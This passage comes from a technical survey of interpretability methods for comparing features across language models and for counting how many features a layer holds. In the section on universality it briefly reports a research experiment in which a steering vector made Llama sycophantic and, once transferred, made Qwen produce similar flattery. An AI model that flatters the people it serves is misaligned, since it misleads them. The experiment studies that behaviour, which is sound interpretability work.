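The filters typically kept about 20% of the pairs. For layer 12 of Gemma 1 2B and layer 14 of Gemma 2 2B, 4,214 of 16,384 latents passed the token filters, and 3,553 remained after shared partners were removed. For Llama 3 8B Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B, only 7% of the pairs remained, and SVCCA was 0.3.

The choice of which feature pairs to keep can change the score a great deal. In one Pythia comparison, removing shared partners raised SVCCA from 0.03 to 0.35. For two SAEs trained on the same TinyStories model with different SAE seeds, removing pairs that fired on full stops and padding raised SVCCA from 0.73 to 0.94, while removing pairs for randomly chosen tokens made no difference.

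The filters are reasonable because they remove pairs that are probably mistakes. For example, a latent that fires on the "!" after a name and one that fires on the "!" after a word about eating have the same top token but may track different things. But the filters also change what the score measures, since it now covers only the latents that have a partner with a similar top token. If 20% of latents pass, distances between two of them make up only 4% of all the distances in the dictionary. If all the other distances were unrelated between the models, an RSA of 0.195 among the selected latents would shrink to about 0.01 for the whole dictionary.

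Some latents may also be paired by accident because the Gemma comparisons used only 22,500 tokens. A latent that fires on just one of those tokens has a correlation of exactly 1 with any latent in the other model that fires only on that token, even if the two fire on different tokens in other text.

Shuffling doesn't address any of this, because it starts from the selected pairs. It tests whether latents that fire together have *any* related arrangement, and with thousands of pairs even a very weak relation passes. Two other baselines are more informative:

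- **A model with random weights.** Lan and colleagues compared SAEs for Pythia-70m with SAEs for a copy whose weights, apart from the token embeddings, were random. The scores were very low and about 1% of pairs survived the filters. SAEs with the same small training budget usually kept 2–4% when both models had been trained, so 1% is not as far below normal as the figure of 20% suggests.
- **The same model with another SAE seed.** Two sets of SAEs for Pythia-70m had an average SVCCA of only 0.376 at matching layers. This is lower than many scores between *different* models, probably because these SAEs had seen about 1% as much data as the public ones.

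The first baseline is good evidence that training the model matters. The evidence would be stronger with a comparison between two random models, since their SAEs might both learn latents for single tokens and match on those. The second baseline shows that a cross-model score depends heavily on the SAEs, so an SVCCA of 0.4 between two models could mean that the models differ or that the SAEs are poor.

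### Learning a map between the models

Model stitching doesn't need matched latents. Researchers run the same text through both models and fit a function that turns the activations of one into those of the other. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, fitted two such maps at once, one in each direction:

T↑(h) = hP↑ + b↑ and T↓(h) = hP↓ + b↓

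The loss is the sum of both maps' squared errors and a penalty when mapping a vector from either model to the other and back doesn't return the original. To test the maps, the team ran the first layers of one model, applied the map to the result, and finished the computation in the other model.

| Pair | Smaller model's loss | Larger model's loss | Small into large | Large into small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
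| Pythia-70m and 160m | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

The numbers are losses for predicting the next token, so lower is better. GPT-2 small stitched into GPT-2 medium predicts about as well as GPT-2 small alone. Gemma 2 2B stitched into the 9B model does clearly worse than either model alone. Chen and colleagues take the results as support for a weak form of universality. They picked the larger model's layer for its high SVCCA similarity to the smaller model's layer, which favoured a good result.

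A whole SAE can also be transferred between models. The team maps the larger model's activation down, applies the small model's SAE, and maps the reconstruction back up. Since the maps are affine (a matrix multiplication plus an offset), the result is itself an SAE for the larger model. It reconstructed activations better than chance but worse than an SAE trained on the larger model, partly because the smaller model has fewer dimensions. A Gemma 2 2B dictionary moved to the 9B model can only read and write within a subspace of at most 2,304 of the 3,584 dimensions, so it can't cover what the larger model represents outside that subspace. A transferred SAE was still a useful starting point for further training, and in the Pythia pair it cut the computation needed to reach high explained variance by 30–50%.

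The assumption behind stitching is that a simple map succeeds only if the two models represent things in similar ways. But a linear map between the Gemma models has about 8.3 million adjustable numbers, so it is not very simple. When fitted on 2,305 tokens or fewer, it can normally match any set of target activations perfectly, even random ones, so only its performance on new text is evidence that the models represent things similarly.

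A probe mapped from one model to another can work on new text even if the models don't share the feature. Suppose model B has one feature for contract language, while model A has separate features for legal vocabulary and formal tone that add up to roughly the same signal. A linear map can send B's direction to the sum of A's two directions. The mapped probe will then detect contracts in A, including on new text, although A has no single feature for them. The transfer shows that the information is linearly available in A, but not that A uses it as a unit.

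Transferring steering vectors is a harder test, because the vectors have to change what the second model does. Chen and colleagues took vectors that set the language of Gemma 2 2B's answers and transferred them to Gemma 2 9B. The vectors for some languages transferred well and others hardly at all, so few languages would be close to the average.

### One dictionary for two models

A crosscoder avoids matching latents after training by giving both models the same ones. It has an encoder and a decoder for each model, but only one list of latent activations:

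z = BatchTopK(½(E_A x_A + E_B x_B) + b)

Training minimises the sum of the two reconstruction errors:

‖x_A − D_A z‖² + ‖x_B − D_B z‖²

(The decoders' offsets are left out here.) Instead of BatchTopK, the earliest crosscoders, by Lindsey and co-workers, used the penalty λ Σ zᵢ(‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖), where dᵢᴬ and dᵢᴮ are the directions that latent i writes in each model. Both versions require the two models to process the same text. Models with different tokenizers split that text differently, so researchers have to match stretches of tokens that spell out the same words.

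To decide whether a latent is shared, researchers compare the lengths of its two directions:

Rᵢ = ‖dᵢᴬ‖ / (‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖)

A ratio near 0.5 marks the latent as shared, near 1 as specific to A, and near 0 as specific to B. The ratio only makes sense if the activations of both models have a similar scale. If A's activations are ten times larger than B's and nobody rescales them, a latent that matters equally to both gets a ratio of 10/11, or 0.91, and looks specific to A.

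The deeper difficulty is that a crosscoder latent fires on the same tokens in both models by definition, so its co-activation is no evidence that the models share a feature. Suppose a latent gets an input of 6 from A's encoder and −1 from B's. The average is 2.5, so the latent can fire for both models, although B's activations alone would have kept it off. Training then gives the latent a direction in B if anything in B's activations correlates with it.

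The objective also favours shared latents. Suppose there is room for one more latent, and a shared one would lower each model's error by 1, while one specific to A would lower A's error by 1.5. The objective favours the shared latent because it lowers the total error by 2, even though the specific one would lower A's error more. Crosscoders can also make the opposite mistake and label a common latent as specific, which matters most for claims about what training added.

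### Llama and Qwen

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) presents the first comparison of this kind between models with different architectures, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. In the paper's standard crosscoder, even the 500 latents most specific to Llama had an average ratio of 0.89, so their decoder vectors for Qwen were still about an eighth as long as those for Llama.

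Their alternative, the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder, divides the latents into three groups before training. One group can read from and write to only Llama, another only Qwen, and the third both models. Jiralerspong and Bricken tested it on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of them specific to one of two simulated models. It recovered more of these specific concepts than the standard crosscoder, but usually with more false positives. They accept the extra false positives because they want to find candidates for a safety audit and check them afterwards.

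The main experiment fixed dedicated latents at 5% of the dictionary, so that share doesn't measure how much the models differ. To check individual latents, the team fitted a linear map between the models, applied it to each latent's direction, and steered both models. Claude Opus 4.1 rated how similar the resulting texts were. A latent got the top exclusivity score of 5 if its effect did not carry over at all. Dedicated latents got this score more often than the most one-sided latents of the standard crosscoder.

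This check has the advantage of not relying on the crosscoder, but it depends on the quality of the map. A poor map would make a shared feature look exclusive to one model, and a flexible map can make different features look alike.

The best-supported latents are one in Qwen for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party's positions and one in Llama for American exceptionalism. In tests on 30 prompts, steering each latent changed its own model's answers and had almost no effect on the other model's. Across five training runs that varied the seed or the size of the dedicated groups, the Qwen latent appeared every time, the Llama latent four times, and some narrower latents about Chinese politics only two or three times.

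Most of the dedicated latents did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour. Even for those that did, Jiralerspong and Bricken claim only that one model has a representation with no direct linear counterpart in the other. They do not claim that Llama lacks the concept of alignment with the Party.

### A dictionary for four model families

*SharedSAE* goes further by asking for one dictionary that works on each model alone. Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, trained it on versions of Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 with around a billion parameters each. About half of the time during training, the four encoders choose the active latents together, with each model's activations scaled to the same total size so that none dominates. The rest of the time, one randomly chosen model picks them for all four. Leaving out a small term for inactive latents, the loss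 is

average error of each model's own reconstruction + average error when one model's latent activations reconstruct another model

The shared dictionary explained 0.803 of the variance on average, compared with 0.831 for separate SAEs, or 96.6% as much. When 128 latents per token were selected independently for each model, about 59 were the same across all four models. A typical latent's activations had a correlation of about 0.79 between models, 1.8 times the correlation for latents from separate SAEs matched after training.

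That last comparison is not quite fair, since the second term of the loss *rewards* latents that behave alike in all four models and the separate SAEs had no such reward. Ognev and colleagues acknowledge that training optimises two of their three tests of sharedness. Their third test, whether a label written for one model fits the same latent in another, is better evidence because the loss contains no labels. Scores for label clarity correlated at above 0.9 across models. But when the team kept only labels that scored at least 0.9 for clarity, about 11% of the label-model combinations remained. (Separate SAEs did no better, at 4–10%.)

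The effects of latents agreed less between models. The correlation was 0.52 for scores of what a latent responds to and 0.48 for scores of its effect on the output. Ognev and colleagues call this partial functional alignment and don't claim that a shared latent plays the same causal role in every model.

The team also froze the dictionary and attached new models to it. Hunyuan-1.8B, from a different company, reached the same explained variance with this dictionary as with its own SAE. This shows that the dictionary isn't tied to the four models it came from. The result isn't independent evidence that Hunyuan already had the same features, because the new encoder learned to activate the latents that the original models had selected. Attaching a model with random weights in the same way would provide a useful baseline for how much agreement the procedure produces by itself.

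### Distance in units of noise

None of these scores says how far apart two models should be before anyone calls them different. In August 2026, Dhor and Chen (2026), in *Intrinsic Structure*, proposed a distance with its own unit. They treat a model's layers as steps in time. They compute 32 functions of the residual stream at one layer and at the next, then fit the matrix that best predicts the later values from the earlier ones and the attention output. The eigenvalues of that matrix, the factors by which it stretches certain directions, do not depend on the coordinates. For example, the matrices

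(0.9, 0; 0, 0.5) and (0.7, 0.2; 0.2, 0.7)

look different but both have eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.5, because the second is the first after a rotation.

To compare two models, Dhor and Chen pair up their eigenvalues and measure the gaps. They express the distance in units of the split-half noise floor, which is the distance between two fits for the same model, each made on a separate half of the text. A distance well above 1 should mean that the models really differ.

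This rule classified all 36 comparisons between model families (12 pairs of models at three depths) as different. It also classified as different all nine comparisons among three copies of Pythia-160M that differed only in the model's seed. Even the closest of those nine was 4.64 times the floor. The first result alone therefore doesn't show that the rule detects differences between families.

The floor was too small a unit because splitting the text captures only sampling noise. Each model's own 32 functions also fit it imperfectly, and more text doesn't remove that error. The distance is still somewhat informative. On a measure that averages over the eigenvalues, copies trained with different seeds were typically 3.9 times the floor apart at middle depth, and models from different families were typically 9.2 times the floor apart. A claim about two kinds of model needs repeated models as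 well as repeated text, and Dhor and Chen conclude that models trained with different seeds should set the baseline.

They also tried SAE latents as the 32 functions, one model at a time. In eight of nine layers, the eigenvalues varied 1.1 to 5.7 times as much between samples of text as they did with functions built for the purpose. The SAE stayed fixed, so the instability can't come from retraining it.

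A second result depends on the choice of latents. With the 32 latents that fired most often, the fitted matrix predicted the next layer worse than it did with random directions in all three models. The errors were typically about twice those of the purpose-built functions. When Dhor and Chen instead picked latents by the variance of their activations, the errors were only 0.7 times as large, so the order reversed. Before the experiment, they had required the expected order to hold in 80% of cases, but it held in 49%. The study therefore doesn't support a general claim that SAE dictionaries are worse than random ones at following a model from layer to layer.

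### From similar arrangement to the same features

The universality hypothesis is that different models converge on similar representations of concepts. Lan and colleagues distinguish a strong form, in which similarly trained models develop the same features and circuits, from a weak form, in which they share general principles but implement them differently.

The best argument that features can be matched across models is that methods with different weaknesses support the same conclusion. Latents that fire together in two models have related arrangements, and the relation nearly vanishes when one model has random weights. Linear maps between models preserve much of a model's ability to predict text. Labels fit the same latent across four model families. Perhaps the most persuasive evidence comes from Jiralerspong and Bricken, who took a vector that made Llama sycophantic, found without any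 SAE, and translated it into Qwen's coordinates through the shared latents. Steering Qwen with the result produced similar flattery. A crosscoder that had merely forced unrelated latents together would be unlikely to produce this effect, though the evidence consists of example answers and not a measured rate.

The weakest step is inferring that two models have the same features because their features are arranged similarly. As Lan and colleagues note, other researchers have found latents for the months arranged in a circle in GPT-2, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. If the twelve latents are evenly spaced, someone could pair January in one model with February in the other, February with March, and so on, and every distance would still agree, so RSA, CKA and SVCCA would all be 1. The arrangement therefore can't show which latent is which. That information comes entirely from the matching, and latents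 that fire on the same text may still do different things in the two models.

Models can also arrange features similarly because of the text they learn from. Months occur in similar sentences, so any model that tracks context will probably place them near one another. Supporters of the hypothesis can accept this, since they expect models to converge *because* they learn from similar data. But this explanation doesn't imply that the models compute with months in the same way. To support that stronger claim, researchers would have to intervene on matched latents and compare the effects. The correlations of around 0.5 in *SharedSAE* are the closest evidence here. The results so far support the weak form of the hypothesis for a selected part of each dictionary.

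### Wording a positive or a null result

A paper reporting a positive result should state how it matched the latents and how many remained. The Gemma result would support the claim that "among the minority of latents that passed our filters, those that fired together in Gemma 2 2B and 9B were arranged more similarly than shuffled pairs, with an RSA of 0.195 against 0.0004," but not the claim that "Gemma 2 2B and 9B have the same features." For a stitched or jointly trained dictionary, the paper should also state that training encouraged the agreement, as in "One dictionary, trained to agree across four models, explains 96.6% as much variance as separate SAEs."

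Null results should be compared with a baseline from within one model. Suppose that 45% of model A's latents have a counterpart in model B, and 60% have one in a second SAE trained on model A. Since 40% go unmatched even within model A, the difference between the models accounts for at most about 15 of the 55 percentage points that go unmatched in B. A paper could report this as "By our matching rule, 45% of A's latents had a counterpart in B, compared with 60% in a second SAE for A."

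A non-significant score is even weaker evidence. Between Gemma 1 2B and Gemma 2 2B, 21 latents for countries had an SVCCA of 0.39, against 0.17 for shuffled pairs, with a p-value of 0.07. In the Pythia models, the score for countries was 0.72. The Gemma result suggests that 21 pairs were too few to tell whether the arrangements are related, not that the two models represent countries differently.

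When a latent seems to exist in only one model, the claim should describe what was tried in the other, as in "We found a direction in Qwen3-8B that controls this behaviour, and our linear map did not carry its effect over to Llama." Saying that Llama has no such feature would also require ruling out that it appears in other layers, in other dictionaries or as a combination of several latents.

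## Claims about how many features a model can hold

Nobody has a list of a model's features to count, so the number in a claim like "this layer represents more than a million features" comes either from a theorem about how many features a layer of that width could hold or from an SAE trained on the layer. Either way, the number depends on details the claim leaves out, such as how many features are active at once, what kind of decoder reads them, and how wide the SAE was.

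### Seven quantities called capacity

Shi and colleagues list seven quantities that researchers call "capacity". In the table, a layer has m dimensions and n features, at most k features are active at once, and wᵢ is the direction of feature i.

| Quantity | Formula | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Overcompleteness | n/m | The number of candidate directions per dimension |
| Per-feature capacity | Cᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖⁴ / Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)² | How much of a dimension feature i has to itself |
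| Welch bound | Largest overlap ≥ √((n − m) / (m(n − 1))) | How much some pair of n unit-length directions must overlap |
| Linear-access width | m grows roughly as k² log n | The width at which one linear map can read every feature |
| Sparse-recovery width | m grows as k log(n/k) | The width at which an optimising decoder can read every feature |
| Information-theoretic capacity | log₂ N ≤ m log₂(1 + 2R/δ) | The number N of activation vectors that stay distinguishable at limited precision |
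| Computational capacity | At most on the order of m²/log m outputs | The number of new features a network can compute |

A feature has capacity 1 if its direction is perpendicular to all the others. Three unit-length directions set 120° apart in a plane have pairwise dot products of −1/2, so each has Cᵢ = 1/(1 + ¼ + ¼) = 2/3. Their capacities add up to 2, the number of dimensions, as would those of two perpendicular features. Since the sum can never exceed the number of dimensions, m, it measures how full a layer is and can't be used to count the features in it.

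The Welch bound is weak in wide layers. For 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions, it guarantees only that some pair overlaps by at least 0.035. In the artificial data that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built with the same numbers of features and dimensions, a feature's overlap with its nearest neighbour averages about 0.15. They estimate that a billion features in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B would produce similar overlap, so overlap alone doesn't rule out that many features.

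Linear access and sparse recovery require different layer widths because they use different decoders. A linear decoder applies the same matrix to every input, while a sparse-recovery decoder solves an optimisation problem for each input to find the sparsest set of features that explains it. If twice as many features are active at once, the linear decoder needs a layer roughly four times as wide, and sparse recovery needs one about twice as wide. In both cases, if the number of active features is fixed, the required width grows only with the logarithm of the total number of features, so width depends mainly on how many features are active at once and much less on how many exist.

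The information-theoretic limit depends on an assumption about precision. If every coordinate lies between −1 and 1 (R = 1) and values closer than δ = 0.01 cannot be distinguished, a layer with 768 dimensions can carry at most 768 × log₂ 201, or about 5,900 bits. Recording which 64 of a million features are active takes about 980 bits, well below this limit. The limit does not show whether later layers could read the information.

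Computing new features is harder than storing existing ones. Shi and colleagues describe a result by Adler and Shavit about networks that compute ANDs, which are outputs that equal 1 only when two particular features are both active. A layer of width m can store a number of sparse features that grows exponentially with m. But if one network design must be able to compute any ordered list of ANDs by changing only its weights, the list can have only about m²/log m entries. This limit assumes fixed depth and precision, and a network built for one particular list may need fewer dimensions.

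Even for one task and one kind of decoder, the answer depends on what counts as success. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition*, calculated how wide a layer must be for threshold units to read off the ANDs of all pairs of features. One standard requires the expected number of wrong outputs to go to zero. A weaker one requires only that all outputs are correct with a probability that goes to one, which tolerates a rare input that causes many errors at once. The threshold for each output can also sit at the midpoint or at its best value. When log n is much larger than log k, the required widths are:

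| | Midpoint threshold | Best threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Expected errors go to zero | 16 k log n | 4 k log n |
| All outputs probably correct | 8 k log n | 2 k log n |

The eightfold gap holds only in that limit. For 20 active features out of a million, the more general formulas in the same paper give about 5,400 dimensions for the strictest combination and 3,200 for the most lenient. A layer with 4,000 dimensions would therefore have enough capacity under the most lenient combination but not under the strictest.

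### Two features in one dimension

The smallest example of the decoder's role has one dimension and two features. Let f₁ and f₂ each be 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, independently, and let the layer store

h = f₁ − f₂

A ReLU decoder reads the first feature as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h). It is right whenever at most one feature is present. If both are present, h is 0 and the decoder reports neither, which happens with probability p². The share of each feature's variance that the decoder recovers is

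R² = 1 − p² / (p(1 − p)) = 1 − p/(1 − p)

This is 0.89 for p = 0.1 and 0.99 for p = 0.01, so two rare features fit almost perfectly into one dimension.

A linear decoder does much worse. The two features contribute equally to the variance of h, so no linear function of h can explain more than half the variance of either. This limit (R² = 1/2) holds no matter how rare the features are.

Shi and colleagues define a measure, the packing degree, that makes the decoder explicit:

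κ = (largest number of features that one decoder recovers with R² ≥ 1 − ε) / m

The decoder has to come from a stated class, and every feature in the set has to overlap with at least one other. With p = 0.01 and a tolerance ε of 0.05, the example has a packing degree of 2 for ReLU decoders and 0 for linear ones. Poor recovery of a feature by a linear probe is therefore weak evidence that the layer doesn't contain it.

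### Room for features and use of that room

A theorem about capacity describes what a layer could hold under certain assumptions. *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation* (2026) applies one to a real model. If each feature is inactive with probability α, the paper says, a layer can hold at most g features per dimension, where

g = 1 / ((1 − α) ln(1/(1 − α)))

For Pythia-410M, the paper uses α = 0.992 and reports about 27 features per dimension, so the layer, which has 1,024 dimensions, could hold about 27,000 features. The formula gives 26 features per dimension for that α, so the paper probably rounded α.

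Most of that figure comes from the assumed sparsity. If features were active half as often, with α = 0.996, the formula would give 45 per dimension. The formula also fails for features that are often active. The paper states that g = 1 at α = 0, but the printed formula divides by zero there, and below α ≈ 0.63 it assigns more capacity to features that are active more often. Even for sparse features, it relies on a result about random directions and a decoder with access to them, and a trained model's directions may not be random.

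A model may also represent fewer features than it has room for. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) studied when a toy model represents all of its features. Each feature the model represents adds interference, and each one it leaves out adds error because it is never reconstructed. In a narrow layer, interference adds more error than omission does, so the model leaves features out. Above a critical width, it represents them all. That width rises with the average number of features active per input. The paper links it to the width at which a decoder with a single thresholding step can still read a fixed dictionary, so in this toy model, how many features training represents is related to how many a simple decoder can read. It is unknown whether the same holds in a language model.

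### Three counts from one dictionary

Researchers who want a number for a particular trained model usually start from an SAE. Suppose a dictionary has four latents that ever fire, with 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 of the activation energy. There are at least three ways to count them, all from a family that ecologists call Hill numbers and use for counting species:

- The number of live latents counts every latent that fires, which gives 4.
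- The entropy count is e^H, where H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ and pᵢ is the share of latent i. Here H = 1.213, so the count is 3.36.
- The participation ratio is 1/Σ pᵢ², which gives 1/0.344 = 2.91.

All three would be 4 if the shares were equal. The entropy count gives less weight to small shares, and the participation ratio gives them less weight still.

The shares also need a definition. Energy is proportional to the square of activation strength, so if the four latents fire equally often and differ only in strength, their shares of mean activation are 0.37, 0.26, 0.18 and 0.18. The entropy count is then 3.83 and the participation ratio 3.66. If a paper reports "effective features" for this dictionary without naming both the formula and the shares, the figure could be any of five numbers from 2.91 to 4.

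In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) propose the entropy count of magnitude shares as an estimator, and divide it by the number of neurons to measure superposition. To validate it, they built 100 toy models that squeeze 20 features through five neurons, trained an SAE with 40 latents on each, and compared the result with a reference value computed from the toy model's weights. The correlation was 0.94. This is good evidence that the estimator ranks models correctly, but it doesn't show whether its scale is right, because an estimator that always returned twice the right number would have a correlation of 1.

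The count can't literally be the smallest number of neurons that could carry the same features without interference, although Bereska and colleagues describe it that way. Four features that vary independently need four perpendicular directions to avoid interference, even if some fire rarely, yet the count is only 3.36 if their shares are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Bereska and colleagues are more careful in their limitations section, where they advise readers to treat the measure as a proxy for a representation's complexity, not a literal count of features, and to use it mainly for comparisons.

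Most of the paper's findings are comparisons of this kind:

- Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, lowered the count by up to half.
- In networks that reverse or sort short sequences, the count never rose above one per neuron, and the networks failed when the team compressed them further.
- In a network learning modular arithmetic, the count dropped sharply when the network began to solve examples it had not seen.
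- Adversarial training, which uses inputs altered to cause mistakes, raised the count on simple tasks and lowered it on complex ones.

Absolute counts are less reliable. In the SAE for one MLP in Pythia-70M, about 21,000 of the 32,768 latents fired. The paper gives the entropy count for this layer as 5,600 in one place and 10,000 in another. The layer has 512 neurons, so that is either 11 or 20 effective features per neuron.

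### What shifts a count

The number of features counted from a single dictionary can't exceed its number of latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend SAEs with 4,096 latents for their 16,384 known features, because they expect SAEs for real models to also have fewer latents than there are features. Even a flawless SAE of that size would find only a quarter of the known features.

A wider dictionary can also inflate the count by splitting latents. If the largest latent in the example splits into two equal halves, the shares become 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, and the entropy count rises from 3.36 to 4.76, although the model is the same. Bereska and colleagues looked for this effect in a network with 64 neurons, using dictionaries from half to 16 times that size. As the dictionary grew, the count levelled off with an L1 penalty of 0.1 or more but kept growing with a penalty of 0.01.

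A plateau in the feature count doesn't establish how many features a model has, because the count changes with the sparsity penalty. At a penalty of 10, the SAE suppressed features altogether. A researcher could therefore find a stable count at each of several penalties and still not know which count describes the model. Comparing two models at the same penalty avoids part of this problem, but the penalty can have a stronger effect on one of them if their activations differ in scale.

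**Dead latents.** Whether a latent counts as live depends on how much text the researchers run. A latent that fires once in 10 million tokens on average has a 90% chance of not firing in a sample of a million, which would make it look dead. Sparsity settings also matter. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark, Matryoshka SAEs got worse when few latents could fire, apparently because many latents died.

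A live latent, meaning one that fires at least once, may still be hardly used. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compared a TopK SAE that used some latents heavily and others hardly at all with a variant that spread its use more evenly. This difference did not show up in the share of latents that were live. Live latents can also be duplicates. On artificial data, researchers can check for duplicates by finding the true feature that each latent matches best and counting how many different features result. If that count is 80% of the number of latents, a dictionary of 4,096 latents tracks only about 3,300 features.

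**Undertraining.** A model that has not finished training can appear to make features share dimensions even when it has enough dimensions for each to have its own. Bal trained toy models with 20 features and 20 dimensions. After 1,500 steps, about 8% of the features appeared to share dimensions when each was absent from 95% of inputs, and about 82% did when each was absent from 99%. After 8,000 steps, none did. Rare features appear in few training batches, so the model takes longer to separate them. The early result is easy to mistake for a real effect because theory also predicts more sharing when features are rarer.

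Bal's measure of sharing may have contributed. It resembles Cᵢ but has ‖wᵢ‖² in the numerator where the standard formula has ‖wᵢ‖⁴, so it also depends on the length of a direction. A direction perpendicular to all the others, with a squared length of 1.2, would score 0.83, below Bal's cut-off of 0.9 for a feature with its own dimension. Some features that appeared to share dimensions may therefore have scored low only because of their length.

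The choice of formula affects another of Bal's results more clearly. In a model with 160 features and 20 dimensions, every feature scored about 0.08, below the cut-off of 0.1 for features the model might have dropped. But their directions had an average squared length of 1.40, so the model had dropped none of them. Bal concludes that a low score can't distinguish a dropped feature from one that overlaps slightly with many others. Cᵢ has the same problem, which checking the length of each direction solves. With the standard formula, however, these features would score about 0.08 × 1.40 = 0.11, above the cut-off. A fixed cut-off is risky in any case, because the 160 values of Cᵢ can add up to at most 20. Their average therefore can't exceed 0.125, and with more than 200 features in 20 dimensions it would have to be below 0.1.

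### Why overlap does not give a total

Ecologists can estimate the number of fish in a lake without catching them all. They catch some, tag them and release them, then catch a second batch and count how many have tags. If a third of the second batch has tags, the first batch was probably about a third of the fish in the lake.

It is tempting to treat two SAEs as two catches. The SAEs for Llama 3 8B that Paulo and Belrose compared had 131,072 latents each, and 30% of the latents were shared. The tagging formula gives

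131,072 × 131,072 / (0.30 × 131,072) ≈ 437,000 features

This number is an illustration of a mistake. Every assumption behind the formula fails for SAEs.

Capture-recapture estimates assume a fixed population, such as the fish in a lake, but the features an SAE can find depend on its size, because wider dictionaries divide features more finely. The matches that *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* reports for dictionaries of 512, 4,096 and 32,768 latents would give totals of about 560, 4,700 and 60,000 features, so the estimate depends mostly on the size of the dictionary.

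The formula also assumes that every feature is equally likely to be found, but in the dictionaries that Gerasimov and colleagues trained, some latents reappear almost every time and others almost never. In an extreme case, every SAE might contain the same 39,322 latents plus 91,750 that no other SAE has. Any two would then share 30% of their latents and the formula would still give 437,000, but each new SAE would add another 91,750 without limit.

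A capture-recapture estimate of how many features a model holds assumes that the two SAEs being compared sample features independently. SAEs for the same layer usually train on the same text, often in the same order, and sometimes from the same starting weights. These similarities increase the overlap between the features they find, which lowers the estimate.

Researchers would also have to recognise every tag. For SAEs, this means counting two features as a match when their similarity is above a threshold. A more lenient matching rule that raised the overlap from 30% to 42% would lower the estimated total to 312,000. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled several dictionaries and removed duplicates to build a better SAE, and a count made that way depends on the threshold in the same way.

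Training settings also change the overlap. With a billion training tokens, Lim and colleagues found that about 64% of latents had a match in both of two other SAEs when 64 latents could fire per token, about 56% when 128 could, and close to zero when 256 could. If every latent had the same independent chance of returning, 64% would imply a chance of 0.8 per SAE and a total of 8,192/0.8, or about 10,000 features. With 256 active latents, the near-zero share would make the estimate extremely large, even though the model is the same.

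Ecology has better estimators for cases where some species are more likely to be found than others. They rely on the species seen only once or twice. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied them to software testing, where a program called a fuzzer feeds generated inputs to other software and engineers want to know how many behaviours it has not yet triggered. The estimators worked reasonably well even for a fuzzer that chose its inputs based on earlier results, so sampling does not have to be perfectly random.

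These estimators would still not suit SAEs. Each input to a program does trigger some behaviour, but a latent that appears in only one dictionary may be a rare feature of the model or an accident of training, and such latents would affect the estimate most. Two dictionaries do support a more modest count. By Paulo and Belrose's matching rule, the two SAEs for Llama together contain about 223,000 distinct latents.

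### Setting a margin for capacity

Comparing how many features two models hold does not require knowing the total for either one, but it does require a margin, which is the largest difference that would be acceptable. For example, a team that wants to replace a layer with a narrower one might accept losing 5% of the original layer's features.

That margin is in units of features, but the team can measure only something like the entropy count. They can use artificial data to convert one to the other. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's toolkit lets researchers change the number of true features, so the team could remove 5% of the 16,384 features, train new SAEs and see how far the entropy count falls. If it falls by 3%, the margin for the entropy count should be 3%. Training one SAE on this data takes 15 to 20 minutes on a single GPU, so training five on data with all the features and five on data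 with fewer would take about three hours.

The result depends on which features the team removes. The most common features in the benchmark fire hundreds of times as often as the rarest, so removing the 819 rarest would barely change an entropy count. A team that cares about rare features needs a different estimator. The conversion also assumes that the artificial data resemble the real layer, so it is worth repeating with several mixes of common and rare features.

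A difference can be much larger than the variation between repeat runs and still fall within the margin. In *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, 13 SAEs of one type explained 0.828 of the variance on average, and 13 of another type explained 0.846. Scores varied between seeds by about 0.001. The difference between the two types is more than 16 times as large, but it would still fall within a margin of 0.02.

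When counts are noisy, a comparison is more likely to be inconclusive. Suppose a team trains ten SAEs on each of two layers and treats counts within 5% of each other as equivalent. Layer A's entropy count is 4% higher than layer B's, with a 90% interval from −1% to 9%. The team has not shown a difference, because the interval includes zero, or equivalence, because it extends beyond 5%.

If the estimate stays at 4%, about 23 SAEs per layer would be enough to show a difference at the 5% significance level. Showing that the difference is below 5% would take about 250 per layer, because the interval would have to be one-fifth as wide.

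The original 20 SAEs support a one-sided claim. The interval's lower end is −1%, so the data rule out A's count being 5% or more below B's. A team that only needs to rule out a shortfall of that size doesn't need more SAEs.

### Wording claims of more, equal and sufficient capacity

| Claim | Wording | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| More | "With the same SAE recipe and width, layer A's entropy count was 12% higher than layer B's (90% interval 8% to 16%)." | Several SAEs per layer, and an interval above zero, or above the margin if the difference is supposed to matter |
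| Equal | "With the same SAE recipe and width, the two layers' entropy counts differ by less than our margin of 5%." | An interval that lies entirely within the margin |
| Sufficient | "One ReLU decoder recovered all 500 of our named features with an R² of at least 0.9 on new text." | A list of features fixed in advance, and one decoder that reads them all |

A claim of sufficient capacity is the easiest of the three to test directly because it doesn't require a total. The text should include passages where many of the features are active at once, because interference is worst then. If a layer stores ten features, a linear decoder can also read any sum or difference of them, so a list of 500 readable properties may come from only ten directions. The example therefore supports the claim that the layer has room for this list, but not the stronger claim that it holds 500 separate features.

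The strongest evidence that a layer is too narrow to hold a set of features is a collision, in which two different combinations of those features produce the same activation vector, because no decoder can then recover which combination was present. One decoder's failure is not enough, because another kind of decoder might succeed.

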